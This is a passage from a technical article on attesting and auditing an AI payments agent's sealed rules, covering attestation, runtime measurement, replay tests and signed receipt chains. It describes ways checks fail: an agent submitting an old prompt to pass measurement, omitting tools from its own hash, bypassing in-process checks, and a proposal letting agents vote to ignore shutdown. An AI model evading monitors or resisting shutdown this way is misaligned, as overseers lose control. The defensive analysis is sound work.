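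RFC 9334 gives the participants standard names. The virtual machine is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party, here the bank, uses the result to decide whether to carry out a payment. AMD or Intel acts as an endorser by vouching for the chip. The finance director provides the reference value for d, and the developer of the enforcement point provides the one for M.

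The bank can get a verdict on the agent's evidence in two ways. In the background-check model, the agent sends its report to the bank, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the verdict. In the passport model, the agent first gets a signed verdict from the verifier, then shows it to the bank. The passport model is convenient if forty suppliers also want evidence, because the agent can reuse one verdict, but each supplier has to decide how old a verdict it will accept.

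RFC 9334 allows one organisation to play several roles. The bank can safely run its own verifier, but if the company ran it, the bank would again be relying on the company's word.

Birkholz and colleagues also note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. The enforcement point in those environments must take the time from the host, and the company could turn the host's clock back to keep using an expired policy. The bank can prevent this by checking the end date in the signed artifact against its own clock.

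The company could also start an approved virtual machine only to relay its genuine reports while a different program sends the payments. To prevent this, the approved virtual machine creates a key pair and includes the public key's digest in the signed report together with N. The bank then accepts payment instructions only over a connection that uses that key. The verifier should also reject any virtual machine in debug mode, which can let the host read its memory. Nikolaichuk's draft also rules out debug-mode environments, because their measurements don't identify the code.

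### Getting the policy into the report

The launch measurement usually does not cover the policy. According to a presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, virtual machine images are generic, while each workload has its own policy. If the payments agent's virtual machine loads its policy after launch, M is the same whether the limit is 500 or 5,000 euros. A bank that checks only M can tell that the approved enforcement software started, but not which limit it enforces.

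SEV-SNP and TDX reports therefore have a separate field for configuration, called HOSTDATA on AMD processors and MRCONFIGID on Intel ones. According to Red Hat, HOSTDATA holds 32 bytes, enough for a SHA-256 digest, and MRCONFIGID holds 48, enough for SHA-384. The director's artifact contains a SHA-256 digest, so if the company used Intel machines, the simplest solution would be to add a SHA-384 digest of the same policy.

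Contrast uses the field for the digest of a whole configuration document, known as initdata, which includes the policy. According to Edgeless Systems, the host starts the virtual machine with this digest in the field. A program inside the virtual machine hashes the document it received, compares the result with the field and copies the policy to encrypted memory. The virtual machine then sends its signed report to a coordinator, which holds a list of permitted documents.

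The host chooses what goes into the field, so the field proves nothing by itself. The protection comes from combining it with the other checks. If the payments policy were part of the document, they would catch a dishonest host in these cases:

| What the host does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Supplies the approved digest but a 5,000-euro policy | The program inside finds that the document doesn't match the field |
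| Supplies the 5,000-euro policy with its correct digest | The coordinator doesn't find that digest on its list |
| Starts an altered image that skips the check inside | The launch measurement M differs from its reference value |

A policy can arrive after launch without weakening the check, as long as its digest was fixed at launch. Edgeless Systems describes an older version of Contrast in which the host delivered the policy to the running virtual machine, which checked it against that digest.

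The bank needs this second value because M can be correct while a weak default policy still gives an administrator access to sensitive data. Contrast and Red Hat's confidential containers both build on Kata Containers, in which a small program called the Kata agent carries out the host's requests inside the virtual machine. The Kata agent, which is not an AI agent, has its own policy for what the host may request. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use the permissive default policy in production. At a minimum, it says, they have to disable a request that lets a cluster administrator run commands in the container and reach sensitive data. As kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains, the configuration document can replace the default policy, and the document's digest then becomes part of the evidence.

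A policy stored in the wrong place can also go unmeasured. Edgeless Systems warns that Contrast doesn't check the integrity of storage volumes other than the container's main one, and this affects ConfigMaps, which Kubernetes users commonly use for settings. If the company kept the payment limit in a mounted ConfigMap, somebody could raise it without changing M or the configuration digest. To detect the change, the enforcement point would have to hash the loaded file and compare the hash with a reference value in the measured document.

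*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents' tool calls. It describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that runs inside a trusted execution environment and allows, blocks or redacts each call. The gateway puts the policy's digest into the attestation before it handles the first call, and later produces signed records in the TRACE format. The project has tested its AMD and Intel verifiers on reports from real cloud machines, but hasn't validated its TPM path this way. The attestation currently covers only the gateway, so a payments tool behind it could still send a different amount from the one the gateway approved.

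### Withholding the model until the software matches

A model's developer may need proof from its customers, just as the bank needed proof from the operator. An organisation that wants to keep its records in-house may ask to run a valuable model on its own servers, where the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. RFC 9334 outlines a solution in which the developer delivers an encrypted model and releases the key only after a successful attestation.

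The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a format for doing this. OPAQUE released it as a developer preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. The model's builder signs the manifest, and so does a custodian, who runs a service called the key broker.

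When the customer's server starts, the virtual machine requests a single-use challenge (a nonce) from the broker. The virtual machine then creates a temporary key pair and returns an attestation that covers the challenge, its own measurement and the temporary public key. The broker can also require evidence from the graphics processor. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and looks for the measurement in the manifest. If every check passes, it encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that only the virtual machine that supplied the evidence can read it. Otherwise, it withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted.

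The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, also by Siddique, runs a small example in which the manifest stays the same and only the reported software changes:

| Request | Measurement in the manifest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved serving software | Yes | Key released |
| Modified serving software | No | Key refused: "measurement not in accepted_measurements" |

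The broker in the example stores the approved manifest's identity in advance. Without this pinned identity, a customer could send a more generous manifest signed with two of its own keys.

This resembles TPM sealing, but a remote broker makes the decision instead of a chip in the customer's building, so the builder can withdraw its approval later. WCM requires the serving software to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop answering and wipe the key from memory. The customer's software does the wiping, so the builder has to review that code before approving its measurement. The builder also has to check for any function that exports the weights, because the customer could use it without changing the measurement.

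The published example doesn't test the hardware. It uses invented attestation data and a placeholder key, and runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary program. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks of the graphics processor. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel cloud servers. A builder would still need to repeat the test on the customer's machines before sending its weights to them.

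The payments company rents its model, so WCM doesn't apply to its agent directly. But the bank could use the same pattern and issue the agent's payment credential only to an enforcement point that attests to policy version 7. The broker would then have to check the policy digest as well as the software's measurement. Otherwise it would release the credential to the approved software whatever limit the policy set.

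### Trusting the chip maker

To rely on any of these reports, the bank has to trust AMD or Intel to design the isolation correctly, keep its certificate keys secret and fix faults in its firmware. Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a chip can sign a report for any software and policy, and the signature will be valid until the manufacturer revokes the key. In 2025, researchers with physical access extracted such keys from fully patched SEV-SNP and TDX machines using equipment that cost under $1,000. AMD and Intel responded that these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

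This matters most when the party under suspicion owns the machine. A company that runs the payments agent in its own server room could attempt such an attack, whereas one that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider would need someone inside the provider's data centre. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to trust named devices instead of every chip from a manufacturer, so the bank could accept reports only from machines in data centres it considers physically secure.

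Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation might one day remove the need to trust the chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that can prove that a specific model generated a specific reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to compute, and then supplies a proof with each reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and the customer can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The developers tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, and measured an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor compared with ordinary use.

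Given what each proof requires, a provider is unlikely to prove every reply, but it could prove a random sample. The payments company would then have evidence about the rented model's weights, which it had to leave out of its seal. The bank would still need a separate attestation for the 500-euro limit, because the enforcement point applies that limit outside the model.

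## Comparing the running system with the sealed reference

A start-up check at six in the morning shows only which rules the payments agent had at that time. By noon, an engineer may have reloaded the settings, a tool's maker may have rewritten its description, or an intruder may have changed the limit in the enforcement point's memory. Aylward (2026) points out in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* that an agent checked only at boot can start in a trusted state and be compromised later. The company therefore has to repeat the measurement while the agent is running.

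### The Attested Governance Artifact cycle

The Attested Governance Artifact (AGA) protocol covers the whole process, from sealing the rules to responding when they no longer match. Its name for the governed system is the subject, and its name for the enforcement point is the portal. For the payments agent, the cycle would run like this:

1. The operator attests the subject by submitting its content, here the agent's prompt and settings, together with its metadata. The software hashes them.
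2. The software seals the digests in a signed policy artifact with an expiry time, the response to a mismatch and, optionally, a baseline of normal behaviour. It then loads the artifact into the portal.
3. Later, somebody submits the subject's current content and metadata, and the software measures them by hashing them again.
4. The software compares the new digests with the sealed ones.
5. It issues a signed receipt for the measurement, whether or not the digests match.
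6. If they differ, the portal acts, for example by cutting the agent off from the network.

Attested Intelligence described version 2.0.0 of its server as if steps 3 to 6 happened automatically: "Every tool call is attested, measured against a sealed cryptographic reference" and logged. The claims in the documentation for version 3.6.6 are much more modest.

| | Early description, version 2.0.0 | Later documentation, version 3.6.6 |
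|---|---|---|
| Measurement | On every tool call, with a configurable interval of 10 milliseconds to an hour | When a caller requests it |
| Expiry | The system fails closed | The next requested measurement terminates the artifact; nothing checks the time on a schedule |
| Revocation | Possible while the agent is running | Takes effect at the next measurement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Detects drift | Records drift, but blocks only if the caller sets enforce=true |
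| Policy on tool calls | The portal is a mandatory boundary | The proxy's default policy records calls and denies none on policy grounds |

Under the later version, an artifact that expires on 1 March stays active until somebody requests a measurement, although the software refuses to delegate work to other agents in the meantime. If the request comes on 8 March, the agent may have worked under expired rules for a week. The exported evidence doesn't record the termination, so an auditor can't find it there.

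The proxy that checks tool calls doesn't fill this gap. Attested Intelligence says that for each call, the proxy evaluates its policy, signs a receipt and links the receipt to the previous one. These steps don't include measuring the subject. An intermediate version of the documentation listed the measuring tools under "Enforcement". Attested Intelligence later changed that heading to "Measurement & decision", which is more accurate.

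An operator can restore much of the behavior promised in the early description by setting up a timer that requests a measurement every few seconds, setting enforce=true, and using a policy that denies some tools. But the company calls the software a reference implementation and doesn't recommend it for production.

### How often to compare

The agent-integrity rule in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* compares digests only at the start of each task. If the payments agent treats every invoice as a new task and finishes it in 20 seconds, no change goes undetected for long. But some agents take thousands of steps on a single task, and a change made after the first step goes undetected until the next task begins.

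Zhou hashes the agent's current tool list at every access and checks it against the agent's certificate (H(t) = H_cert), which takes very little time. On an Apple M2 computer, hashing a list of ten tools took 5.1 microseconds, and hashing a list of 100 took 51.6. All the governance steps together, including recording the call, added about 0.62 milliseconds to calls that typically take 50 to 500 milliseconds.

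Larger items take too long to check this way. Hashing 100 gigabytes of model weights takes roughly a minute, so an operator that runs its own model will check the weights when they load and only occasionally after that.

That leaves checks at intervals. Let T be the time between checks in seconds, r the number of calls a second, and d how long a temporary change lasts. Then:

```
calls that can follow a change unseen   ≤  r × T
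chance of catching a temporary change   =  d / T    (for d below T, at a random moment)
```

With a check every 60 seconds and two calls a second, up to 120 calls can follow a change before a check detects it. The average is 60, because a change at a random moment comes, on average, 30 seconds before the next check. A change that lasts only 6 seconds has a 6/60, or 10%, chance of being caught, because a check must fall within those 6 seconds.

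| Time between checks | Calls that can go unseen | Chance of catching a 6-second change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 60% |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 0.2% |

An attacker who knows that the check runs every minute, on the minute, can raise the payment limit one second after a check, send the money and restore the old limit before the next check, without being detected. Random gaps between checks prevent the attacker from timing the change this way. If the gaps average 60 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last check ran doesn't help predict the next one, and a 6-second change has a 9.5% chance of detection whenever it starts.

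Infrequent checks are still good at catching careless changes, because a careless person doesn't change the setting back. Grok's altered prompt stayed in use for hours in May 2025, and its faulty July update stayed in use for 16 hours, so an hourly comparison with an approved version would have exposed both.

The payments agent's settings can be checked at different frequencies. Its enforcement point can compare the limit, the prompt and the tool list with the sealed reference before every payment, because payments are hard to reverse, and check the tools' code every few minutes. Reading an invoice moves no money, so the regular check is enough for it.

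### Who takes the measurement

In AGA, the caller gives the measuring tool the subject's content. Attested Intelligence describes a setup in which Claude seals artifacts and measures integrity when a user asks it to. This is convenient for a demonstration, but an agent whose prompt has changed could submit the old prompt, and the software would sign a genuine receipt for a match. The agent should not have access to the sealing tool either, because that tool automatically loads each new artifact into the portal.

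Zhou's rule has a similar weakness. The proof that an agent loses access when its tools change holds only if the verifier hashes the agent's true list of tools. In the privacy-preserving version, the agent computes H(t) itself, so a compromised agent that had acquired a web browser could leave it off the list and still prove a match with the certificate.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes checks that run inside an agent's own process as self-regulation, not governance. An agent that can write code may write code that bypasses them, and nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent. The paper also distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent requests permission from a policy engine but could skip the request, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the engine. In the paper's reference implementation, which comes from Kyvvu, a company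 with which the first author is affiliated, "agents call the engine before each step". This is enforced compliance only if an agent's code cannot leave out the call.

The best place to measure a parameter is where it takes effect. Each request to the payments company's rented model includes the system prompt, so a gateway on that connection can hash the prompt the provider receives. The gateway can fetch the tool descriptions from the tool servers without going through the agent, and it already holds the payment limit in its own memory. The gateway should be out of the agent's reach, preferably on another machine.

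Even then, an intruder who can't forge a match may be able to kill the measuring program. A monitor that reports only mismatches would then show nothing wrong, so the system has to treat a missing measurement like a mismatch.

### Permission that runs out

Short-lived tokens make an agent's permission lapse unless somebody renews it. In Aylward's protocol, the agent regularly sends evidence of its state to an outside authority. If the authority accepts the evidence, it returns a liveness token, a signed statement that the agent was in a verified state at its last check-in. The token identifies the agent's public key and the particular installation, and has an expiry time. After it expires, others should no longer trust the agent to do its usual work.

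The bank could require a token less than five minutes old with every payment from the payments agent. If the authority found a 5,000-euro limit in the evidence, it would withhold the next token, and the bank would refuse payments within five minutes. An intruder who blocks the connection between the company and the authority gains little, because the token can't be renewed without it. With an ordinary revocation list, blocking the connection can keep notice of a revocation from arriving.

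Aylward proposes check-ins every 24 hours for simple chatbots, every hour for coding assistants, every five minutes for trading bots, and continuously for systems that control critical infrastructure. These intervals are illustrative, and operators can tune them. A system making two calls a second would make 600 calls between five-minute check-ins.

The rules for lost connections weaken the scheme. A trading bot may work offline for an hour on cached approvals, enough for 7,200 calls at the same rate, and the two lowest tiers may work offline indefinitely, so an attacker has a reason to cut the connection. Agents in the tier for critical infrastructure get only five minutes before they must switch to a restricted mode that allows pre-approved safe operations and contact with the authority. A bank that insists on a fresh token avoids the problem, because the agent's offline allowance doesn't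 affect what the bank accepts.

Tokens also make the authority a point of failure, since if it is down for longer than a token's lifetime, every agent that depends on it stops. The proposal is Aylward's individual draft. No standards group has backed it so far, and its expiry date was 30 July 2026.

### A model behind an interface

None of this reaches the weights of the rented model. Zhou proposes to test a hidden model through its answers. The agent's records preserve each request, the model's label, the random seed and the reply. A verifier later runs the declared model on the same request and compares the two replies character by character:

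```
CharMatch = positions with the same character / length of the longer reply
```

The replay passes if its score reaches a threshold θ. The score is sensitive to small shifts in the text. Comparing "approve" with "approved" gives 0.875 because seven of eight character positions match, but adding a space before "approve" leaves only one match and lowers the score to 0.125.

The verifier needs the genuine request, because a compromised agent could otherwise supply a request that fits its false reply. In Zhou's design, whoever sends the request signs its digest, so the agent can't swap the request afterwards.

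How much do successful replays prove? Let M be the declared model and M′ the one that actually answered. The verifier draws n requests independently from D, the distribution of requests that the agent normally receives, and M′ passes on all of them. If M′ would fail on a share p of the requests in D, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The significance level α is the chance below which the verifier considers such luck implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible, which Zhou calls ε:

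```
ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3%. The verifier can be 95% confident that M′ would fail the comparison on at most 3% of normal requests. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 passes.

A 3% bound on differing replies still allows 300 among 10,000 invoices, and a fraudster may need only one. If a backdoor reacts to a single supplier's name, and that name appears in one request out of 10,000, then 100 random replays have about a 1% chance of including it. The bound still correctly limits how often replies differ, but it doesn't limit the damage they do.

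The formula also applies only if every replay passes. An unchanged model that passes each replay with a probability of 95% has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row. If the verifier allows five failures in 100, the bound rises to about 10%. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how consistently an unchanged model reproduces its outputs.

Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers. The study used 100 prompts from six kinds of task, with ten repetitions each and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. Zhou gives the total as 5,400 calls, although that design would require 9,000. These are the average scores when each model's replies were compared with one another:

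| Model | CharMatch with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.114, lower than the average for replies from any single model. The gap is very large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but so small for Kimi K2.5 that a few replays would provide little evidence. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all reason internally before they answer, and all three scored low. Replay may therefore work poorly on many newer models, which also reason this way.

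A single comparison is often wrong. Zhou searched for the threshold that best separates replies by the same model from replies by different ones. Even with word overlap, the best of the study's four measures, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to 41 percentage points. The choice of threshold also matters. Zhou recommends 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, and describes the average score of 0.114 between different models as well below 0.10. Because 0.114 is above that threshold, a substitute with an average score would pass.

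Detection worked far better in an experiment with tampered models. Zhou trained three kinds of backdoor into each of three open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Ten replays detected about 99% of the substitutions, and the rate was at least 90% in each of 357 configurations. These backdoors were easy to spot, however. The altered models' replies scored only 0.057 against the originals, so the training must have changed almost everything they wrote. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods may leave fewer traces.

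Comparing two replies of 512 tokens takes less than a microsecond, but the verifier has to run the model again to get the second reply. Replaying everything would at least double the computation, while replaying 100 of 10,000 invoices adds about 1%. If the replies are confidential, a zero-knowledge proof can show that they match without revealing them, but it doesn't prove that the declared model produced the reference reply. For replies of 1,024 characters, the proof takes 174 milliseconds to create and 1.3 milliseconds to check.

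Replay also requires someone to run the declared model. With open weights, the verifier can use its own copy. With a closed model, it usually has to ask the provider, and if the provider has replaced the model, the original and replayed replies both come from the replacement and may well match. Replay can therefore expose a reseller or an operator who substitutes another model, but it is a weak check on the provider. The payments company can at least save the replies to a fixed set of requests on the day of approval and rerun the requests every month. A drop in the scores would show that something has changed since approval.

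If several agents work in sequence, an agent that can't be replayed weakens the evidence for every agent after it. Suppose a separate agent that can't be replayed reads the invoices and passes the amounts to the payments agent. A successful replay of the payments agent shows that it handled the amounts properly, but not that the first agent read them correctly.

### Matching digests, changed behaviour

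A digest mismatch means some sealed data differs, even if only by a harmless comma. Behavioural drift is a change in what the agent does, and it can occur while every digest still matches, because the provider may have updated the model under the same label or the invoices may have changed. The company can detect drift only by comparing statistics with a baseline, so it needs a threshold, and any threshold produces some false alarms and misses.

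AGA's behavioural monitor looks for unauthorised tools, excessive call rates and forbidden sequences of calls. It could report that the payments agent, which normally sends 40 payments a day, has sent 300. Slow changes are harder to notice, which is a good reason to seal the behavioural baseline with the rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* cites Rath's study of multi-agent systems, in which behaviour moved away from the original configuration in steps that each seemed tolerable. If the share of invoices that the agent pays without asking anyone rises by one percentage point a week, a comparison with the previous week never reaches a two-point threshold, but a comparison with the baseline from the day of approval reaches it in the second week.

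Neither digests nor baselines reveal faults that were there from the first day. In version 3.6.2 of the AGA proxy, a rule with the misspelt name "denied_pattern" blocked nothing, and a correctly spelt rule against the deletion command "rm -rf" failed to block the same command in capitals. The policy file would still have matched its digest. The payments company can look for such faults by regularly submitting a fake invoice for 620 euros to a test copy of the agent and checking that the enforcement point refuses it.

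### Responding to a mismatch

The enforcement point can refuse one call, isolate the agent or stop it. For the payments agent, these responses have quite different costs if the alarm turns out to be false:

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The gateway rejects a payment and the agent carries on | One late payment and a few minutes of somebody's time | The agent may try another route |
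| Isolate | The gateway closes the connection to the bank and withdraws the agent's credentials, but the process keeps running | All payments wait until somebody has investigated | The agent may still affect systems inside the company |
| Stop | The process ends, and restarting it requires approval | The same delay, plus the restart and any half-finished payments | Evidence in memory is lost unless the gateway saved it first |

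Refusing a single call makes sense when only that call is at fault, such as a payment of 620 euros. If the payment limit has changed, the next payment will be checked against the wrong limit too, so it is better to isolate the agent, which also keeps its memory available for the investigation. Behavioural drift is weaker evidence, so it is usually enough to have a person approve payments for a while. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls this kind of response "steer" and places it between letting an action pass and blocking it and ending the task.

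The company can estimate when isolating the agent saves money. For example, if an afternoon without payments costs 1,000 euros and ignoring a real change would cost 50,000, isolation is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 50 is genuine. Zhou's system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3.3% a run with 95% confidence. A company that updates its tools every week will get more false alarms, because each update causes a mismatch until somebody signs the new version.

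Stopping a system is riskier when people depend on it, as in Aylward's example of an order to shut down a hospital. Under Aylward's proposal, high-risk agents that receive a validly signed shutdown command can vote on it. If more than 75% consider the command anomalous, they ignore it, switch to restricted mode and alert a human review board. This protects against a compromised authority, but it also lets the agents block their own shutdown. Requiring several people to sign a shutdown command would reduce the same risk without giving the agents that power.

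The checking component can also fail. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that when it does, agents must stop wherever regulation requires guarantees. It recommends redundant components and blocking actions by default when a check times out. For new policies, it recommends a trial in which the engine only records what it would have blocked. The trial needs an end date, because without one the engine may go on recording violations without blocking them.

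Responding to a mismatch can't stop calls the system has already made. Any call made between the last match and the first mismatch is suspect. If the check runs every minute and the system makes two calls a second, there can be 120 suspect calls. The company should review every payment among them and ask the bank to recall any that the approved rules would have refused.

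## Keeping records that an outsider can check

To review the suspect payments, the company has to know what the agent requested, what the enforcement point decided and which policy it applied. An ordinary log may contain all of this, but anyone who can write to the log can also edit it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes logging from evidence. Logging helps developers find faults, while evidence is for an auditor who may have to interpret it years later with access to only part of the system. Evidence records must all have the same fields, and each record must be signed.

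### A receipt for a refused payment

A receipt is a signed record of one decision by the enforcement point. Suppose the payments agent tries to pay an invoice for 600 euros. The enforcement point refuses and issues this receipt:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1042 | Exposes gaps in the sequence |
| Time | 14 December 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | Shows whether the policy was in force |
| System | payments-agent/production | Rules out a receipt from the test agent |
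| Acting for | Accounts department | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Policy | Version 7, sha256:… | Identifies the sealed rules |
| Request | send_payment, with a salted digest of the amount, supplier and account | Fixes the request without publishing it |
| Rule applied | limit_eur | Gives the reason for the decision |
| Decision | Deny | |
| Effect | None | |
| Previous receipt | Hash of receipt 1041 | Links the receipts |
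| Signature | Made with the gateway's key | Exposes later changes |

The policy digest ties the decision to the seal. An auditor hashes the policy file and compares the result with the digest in the receipt and the one in the finance director's signed artifact. If all three match, the auditor can open the policy, find the limit of 500 euros and confirm that the refusal was correct. A version number alone wouldn't be enough, because the company could have signed two different policies as version 7. As at start-up, the enforcement point has to compute the digest from the settings in its memory rather than copy it from the artifact.

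Some formats have no category for refusals. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual's draft, proposes a detailed record for agents' payments, contracts and other consequential actions. It allows five outcomes: completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and pending confirmation. The company would have to record the 600-euro refusal as "failed", and an auditor couldn't tell it from a payment that failed because the network was down. Refusals are the best evidence that a limit works, so the company should choose a format that records them separately.

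### Linking the receipts

A signature protects the contents of a receipt, but it doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole receipt. A hash chain makes most deletions visible by including in each receipt a hash that depends on all the earlier ones. Emirdag's version works like this:

```
content_hash(n) = SHA-256(contents of receipt n)
chain_hash(n)   = SHA-256(content_hash(n) || chain_hash(n−1) || time(n) || agent ID)
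```

The contents exclude the chain fields and the signature, and the first receipt uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous hash. If somebody changes receipt 1042 from "deny" to "allow", its content hash and chain hash both change. Receipt 1043 still contains the old chain hash, which no longer matches the new one. If somebody deletes receipt 1042, receipt 1043 contains a hash that no remaining receipt produces.

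An auditor can check the chain on a computer with no network connection. The auditor needs the receipts, the policy, the signed artifact and two pinned keys, one for the director and one for the gateway. The check has five steps:

1. Verify the director's signature on the artifact, then hash the policy and compare the digests.
2. Verify the gateway's signature on every receipt.
3. Recompute all the content hashes and chain hashes in order, and check that no number is missing.
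4. Check that each receipt contains the digest of the policy in force at that time.
5. Apply the policy to each request again and compare the result with the recorded decision.

The last step works because the same policy and request always give the same decision. Tallam relies on this to expose a compromised decision component, because its recorded decisions would not follow from the recorded rules. The auditor needs the real requests for this step, so the company has to disclose the 600-euro amount and its salt.

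Emirdag also lets the company remove a sensitive field before signing, provided the receipt keeps the SHA-256 digest of the original value. A payment amount is easy to guess, so the company would need to add a salt here too.

### The receipt at the end of the chain

To test how well a hash chain detects deletions, Tallam deleted one record at a random position from a sealed log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions. Adding a periodic attestation of the chain's head, a signed statement of the latest hash, raised detection to 100%.

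Checking the bare chain did not detect the deletion in the trials where the last record was deleted. No later record contains that record's hash, so the shorter chain is still consistent.

The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the logs. In a log of n records, a random deletion hits the last one with probability 1/n, so logs of eight or nine records would give a miss rate of about 11.8%. With 1,000 records, the bare chain would detect 99.9% of random deletions. But someone who wants to hide the latest payment will delete the last record, or the last fifty, and a bare chain will miss that every time. Tallam's experiment, which used a simulated agent, confirms how chains work but doesn't estimate how safe a real log would be.

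Periodic attestation also leaves the newest receipts unprotected. If the gateway attests the head every hour, and the latest attestation covers receipt 1042, someone can still remove receipts 1043 to 1050 before the next attestation. Tallam adds that an attacker may steal the signing key or suppress the attestations. An auditor who expects an attestation every hour can at least notice that one is missing.

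### A witness who keeps the old hash

The company could rewrite the chain without stealing a key. After an embarrassing payment, it could delete the receipt, renumber the later ones, recompute every hash and sign everything again. The new chain would pass all five of the auditor's steps. The company could also replace its own attestations of the head.

An outside witness prevents this by keeping a record the company can't replace. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a product in which a witness stores a signed checkpoint of the log, then accepts a later checkpoint only if it extends the earlier one. Suppose the witness stores a checkpoint covering 1,042 receipts on Monday, and the company presents one covering 1,300 on Friday. If the company has altered receipt 900 since Monday, it can't prove that Friday's log begins with Monday's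 1,042 receipts. Signing the altered log with its own key doesn't help, because the witness still has Monday's checkpoint. The transparency logs for signed artifacts use the same mathematics.

The witness receives only checkpoints and proofs, so it never sees an invoice. Traefik Labs, which makes gateway software, suggests using an auditor or a separate risk team as the witness. The bank should prefer the auditor, since a risk team works for the company it would be checking.

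The founder of Traefik Labs said a witness makes it possible to challenge a rewritten history "even when the operator controls the log and its signing key". This protection covers only the history up to the witness's last checkpoint. The company can still rewrite anything newer, or show the bank a second log that the witness never received. The bank should therefore require the witness's signature on the checkpoint and check the checkpoint's age. The description comes from the vendor, which planned to make the product generally available by 30 September 2026.

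Emirdag gives the outsider a larger role. An "Evidence Custodian", with no financial or operational interest in the agent, checks each record against the chain before admitting it and then stores it. The company can't lose or withhold a record that the custodian holds, but it has to entrust more data to another organisation.

### Actions without a receipt

Chains and witnesses protect only the receipts that exist. If an engineer knows the bank password and makes a payment through the bank's website, the enforcement point issues no receipt, so the numbering has no gap. An outsider therefore can't tell from the receipts whether the company recorded every action.

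A receipt also doesn't show that a permitted action took place. The "allow" receipt for a 140-euro invoice records a decision, but the bank may then reject the transfer or the connection may fail. Likewise, someone may have paid the 600-euro invoice by another route despite the "deny" receipt.

For the payments agent, the easiest remedy is to compare the receipts with the bank statement. If the month's receipts permit 412 payments and the statement lists 413, at least one payment has no receipt. If the statement lists 411, at least one permitted payment never went through. The auditor should match individual payments as well as totals, because the totals would still agree if there were one error of each kind. This check works because the bank keeps its own record, but there may be no such independent record when an agent reads a customer's file.

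When receipts are missing, Tallam wants the auditor to treat the gap as unknown activity and work out what could have happened. If receipt 1043 is lost, and every payment went through an enforcement point that applied the sealed limit, the missing decision led to at most one payment of up to 500 euros. Each recovered receipt narrows the possibilities. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, Tallam's reconstruction from partial records never excluded an action that had occurred.

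### Giving one component the credentials

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to make unrecorded actions impossible by controlling who is able to act. Their design has a Gateway that decides, an Effector that carries out permitted actions and a Recorder that keeps the chain. For the payments agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment but has no bank credentials.
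2. The Gateway checks the proposal against the policy and signs an "allow" or a "deny".
3. After an "allow", the Effector sends a record of the payment to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
4. The Effector then uses the bank credentials to make the payment.

If only the Effector can pay, and it never pays without an acknowledgement, every payment has a record that was written before the payment was made. But if the Effector crashes between the third and fourth steps, the chain contains a record of a payment that never happened. A second record containing the bank's transaction number would show whether the payment happened.

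Rhodes and Kang also bound the chance that an attacker gets a false record past the validator. In simplified form, the bound is:

```
P(false record accepted) ≤ P(forged signature or hash collision) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

The first term is negligible with modern cryptography. The others depend on how well the company runs its systems. They are the chances that an action goes unrecorded (ε_tc), that a step depends on an undeclared input (ε_dep), and that the Recorder's clock runs backwards (ε_clock). If there is a 1% chance that the bank credentials leak and someone uses them, the bound can't fall below 1%, however strong the signatures are. The result also assumes that nobody has compromised the Gateway's or the Recorder's signing key.

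The payments company's staff also need access to the bank, which breaks the condition that only the Effector can pay. Giving the agent its own bank account, with credentials that no employee holds, would restore the condition for that account.

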